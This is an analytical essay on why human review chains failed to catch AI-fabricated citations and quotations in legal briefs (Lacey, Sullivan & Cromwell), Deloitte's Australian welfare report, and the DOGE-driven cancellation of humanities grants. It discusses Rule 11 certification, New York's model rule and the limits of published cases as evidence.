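### One lawyer, then two firms

In the simplest failures, only the operator checks the output. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer revised a brief with an AI tool and did not verify the citations. The other side told the court that the brief contained made-up quotations and false statements of law. The same lawyer who had misjudged the brief decided what needed fixing, and filed a correction the next day that only removed the quotation marks and left the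 false descriptions of the cases in place.

More than one person worked on the brief in *Lacey*, a woman's lawsuit against her insurer. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published the sanctions order with the lawyers' sworn statements, so outsiders can trace how the errors passed from one person to the next.

A senior partner at the law firm Ellis George, busy preparing for another trial, used three AI research tools to outline the brief, with case citations. He emailed the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates, who also represented the plaintiff, without mentioning the AI. A K&L Gates associate wrote the draft and verified the cases he had found himself, but assumed that the partner's citations had already been checked. A K&L Gates partner gave general comments and presumed that Ellis George would check the citations before filing. The Ellis George partner assumed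 that someone had already checked them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

The K&L Gates lawyers were the second people to handle the citations, and they did not know that AI had produced them. Their firm blocked untrained staff from using specialist legal AI tools, but that did not protect the lawyers from AI output in an email from a colleague they trusted. In experiments, labelling material as AI-generated has mixed effects on checking, but here a warning could have corrected the lawyers' false belief that the citations came from a careful lawyer's own reading. They also did not ask where the citations came from.

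The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed by the court as special master to handle disputes over evidence. He found the cited cases persuasive and looked them up to learn more. When he could not confirm two of them, he emailed the lawyers, who sent a new version the same day without those two errors but with about half a dozen others. They knew by then that some of the research was false, but they did not check the rest. The K&L Gates partner later said he had been confident that the problem went no further.

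Wilner is the clearest example in these incidents of a separate reviewer stopping an error. He wrote that he had almost included the invented cases in a judicial order. He had no stake in the brief and could demand an explanation, but he also had a practical reason to look up the cases, because he meant to rely on them. He refused to consider the brief, denied the plaintiff the documents she wanted and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

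### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, as far as the lawyer knows after a reasonable inquiry. This applies regardless of who did the research or what tool they used. The person who signs is responsible for the certification and may also be the operator, as in *Lacey*.

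Newer guidance applies the same principle to AI. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analyses the rules for New York lawyers, which draw on a 2024 American Bar Association opinion. Under that opinion, lawyers should understand a tool's capabilities and limits and verify its output as far as the tool and the task require. They may check less if earlier testing gives them good reason to rely on the tool, much as the UK's audit regulator lets validation replace some review. In March 2026, New York's courts adopted a model rule that individual judges may apply. It requires anyone filing an AI-assisted document, including people without a lawyer, to make sure independently that it contains no fabricated material. Their signature attests that they did.

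The advantage of this approach over shared responsibility is that the court knows whom to question, and the signatory can't blame a junior colleague or the software. But the rule doesn't settle who will open each cited case, and in *Lacey* every lawyer left that to another. Wilner called the episode a "collective debacle" and penalised the firms but not the individual lawyers, whose admissions and apologies he considered sincere.

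A signatory may also have no time to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional conduct rules over authorities that AI had invented. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. The leniency seems fair, but it doesn't give the next certifier time to check a document that arrives shortly before a deadline. An organisation that wants a signature to show that someone checked the document has to schedule time for the check.

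Williams objects that lawyers can't match their checking to a tool's reliability without evidence on how often it fails at a given legal task, how badly, and how likely a reviewer is to notice. He finds no adequate body of such evidence, so courts and bar associations prescribe training, checklists and careful review instead. The objection is stronger for subtler faults, where a lawyer has to decide how much of the research to repeat, than for invented cases, where a lawyer can look up every citation without knowing the tool's error rate.

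### Second reviews that missed the errors

In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion containing invented citations. The firm had more rules than most, and Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) describes two compulsory training modules and an office manual that told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026), the firm told the judge that its lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that a second review had also missed the false citations. Boies Schiller Flexner, a law firm on the other side of the case, found them.

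The second review also missed human mistakes. The firm listed roughly 40 corrections and attributed some of them at least partly to manual error. This suggests that the review was weak in general, not only at catching errors in fluent AI text. Above the Law recommends that a junior lawyer, and then a more senior one, check every citation against the printed cases. That would probably work if both did it. But the firm already required a citation review, and another reviewer helps little if none of them opens the cases.

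Deloitte's Australian report raises the same problem in consulting. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the firm to review the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. In a letter that the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said the employment department had agreed that it could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own AI platform to shorten a court case summary and to complete and format the citations.

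CFO Dive reported that the result included a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to research papers that do not exist. Formatting footnotes probably seemed too minor to need close review. But a language model completing a partial citation may invent plausible details, and the finished footnote then looks tidier than the draft. The client had approved AI for a task that sounded riskier, but the known errors came from clerical work at the end.

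Deloitte has given two accounts of its review. In a September 2025 letter, it said its team had been trained to check output against source material, and that its review had corrected some but not all of the errors in the AI output. In October, its chief executive apologised to the employment department because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts could be true if somebody read the footnotes without looking up the sources, but they suggest different remedies. The firm needs a better procedure if the reviewer followed the existing one and missed the errors, whereas a reviewer who skipped it needs more time or closer supervision.

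Deloitte refunded A$97,587, or 22 per cent, of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Australian Greens party's account of a Senate hearing.

### A signatory who could object but not refuse

In the humanities grants case, the second person saw the errors but had no power to act on them. In April 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, directed the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal funding agency. They wanted to remove projects connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). CBS News reports that they chose which grants to flag without examining applications or underlying materials, and that they used ChatGPT to help write the reasons for cancelling.

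The grants chosen for cancellation included studies of ancient Jewish texts and of the plastics industry. According to the Authors Guild, which sued over the cancellations, the agency's acting chair told DOGE that many of the reasons for cancellation "mischaracterized" the grants. DOGE overruled him, and he acknowledged in an email that the decision was DOGE's. The cancellation letters still carried his signature, which DOGE had added, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

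To anyone who received a letter, the agency appeared to have divided the work properly, with DOGE proposing and the chair approving. The chair knew enough to challenge the choices but lacked the influence, which US bank supervisors consider essential to effective challenge. Grant holders could not tell from his signature what he thought of the decision.

In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful. She found that DOGE had no legal authority to make them and that they violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, so the ruling does not depend on how accurate ChatGPT was. On responsibility for the AI output, the government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had sorted the grants by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s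 cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*.

The agency already had a review process that might have exposed the errors, but such a process is little use if the people in charge can bypass it. Katersky and Charalambous (2026) report in *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* that McMahon found DOGE's process did not "even resemble" the agency's.

### Why outsiders found what insiders missed

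Outsiders often knew something the reviewers did not, or had a stronger motive to look for errors. Emails released by DEWR, the Australian employment department, show that a welfare academic took the errors in Deloitte's report to a journalist. Two of the four sources the newspaper first asked about were books attributed to the same legal scholar. Specialists in a small field are likely to know which books their colleagues have written, whereas a consultant has to look them up. Boies Schiller had a stronger motive, because a law firm gains by finding faults in its opponent's motion.

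Other reports from large accounting firms have had problems with facts or sources. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under real researchers' names. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026 after several organisations said that its claims about their use of AI were untrue. KPMG could have caught this by sending each organisation the passage about it before publication.

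The next month, The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) reported on publications meant to win consulting work in the Middle East. Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, points out that one link in them ended with ChatGPT's web domain. Anyone who read the footnotes slowly could have noticed it. None of these documents was an audit of a company's accounts, so the firms' errors in them are not evidence that the review chain for audits fails.

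The drawback of relying on outsiders is that they see the work only after it has gone out. The Australian newspaper contacted Deloitte seven weeks after the date on the report. Klokner (2026), in *AI in the Audit Room*, reports that even internal auditors often find AI errors only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. She adds that most organisations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works. One such test could be to plant false citations in drafts.

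### Errors that are not in the text

Nearly all the errors in these cases were visible in the text. For example, a reader could search for an invented citation and find nothing. Williams contrasts such errors with omissions in AI-drafted legal documents, such as a binding decision that the tool failed to mention. A reviewer can find every citation correct and still approve a brief that ignores the most important case, because nothing in the text shows that it is missing. Williams cites a New York judge who considers the neglect of binding appeal decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings.

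He concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. This is slightly overstated, because a lawyer who knows the field may notice at once that a famous case is missing, and the opposing side will usually mention a decision that helps it. But both use knowledge from outside the document, and a certifier who only reads the text and checks its references does not have that knowledge.

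Deloitte's report may contain an example. The academic and the newspaper could check its footnotes against library catalogues and court records, but they could not have told from the report whether the AI-assisted analysis of the welfare system's code had missed a fault. Such a fault could matter far more to welfare recipients than a false footnote. There is no evidence that the analysis missed one, but a second person would have had to examine the code to find out.

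New York's model rule focuses on fabricated material, which is sensible because courts need to trust what they read. But a lawyer could comply with that part of the rule and still miss an earlier decision that should have settled the case.

### What the cases cannot show

Published cases are a biased sample of AI errors, because errors that a certifier catches in time seldom become public. In a rare exception, Deloitte's September letter mentions that reviewers corrected some errors, but it gives no number. Errors that outsiders can easily prove also get more attention than omissions and poor judgement.

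Williams reports that one database lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucinations in legal cases. This total doesn't show how well review works, because nobody has counted the AI-assisted filings that lawyers reviewed or the errors they removed. If each incident were one error that escaped review, the same total could result from about 4,600 errors with reviewers catching half of them, or from about 46,000 with reviewers catching 95 per cent.

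The cases also can't show whether separation of duties reduces errors. That would require comparing the number of errors left in documents with a separate certifier and in similar documents without one. A firm with several reviewers may appear in the news because it is large and files many documents, even if its error rate is low.

The explanations also come largely from people with a stake in how the failures were explained. The *Lacey* lawyers gave theirs under oath while facing sanctions, Deloitte was writing to a client, and the Authors Guild was a party to the grants case. Wilner accepted the lawyers' account, but only they could know what each had assumed when the outline arrived.
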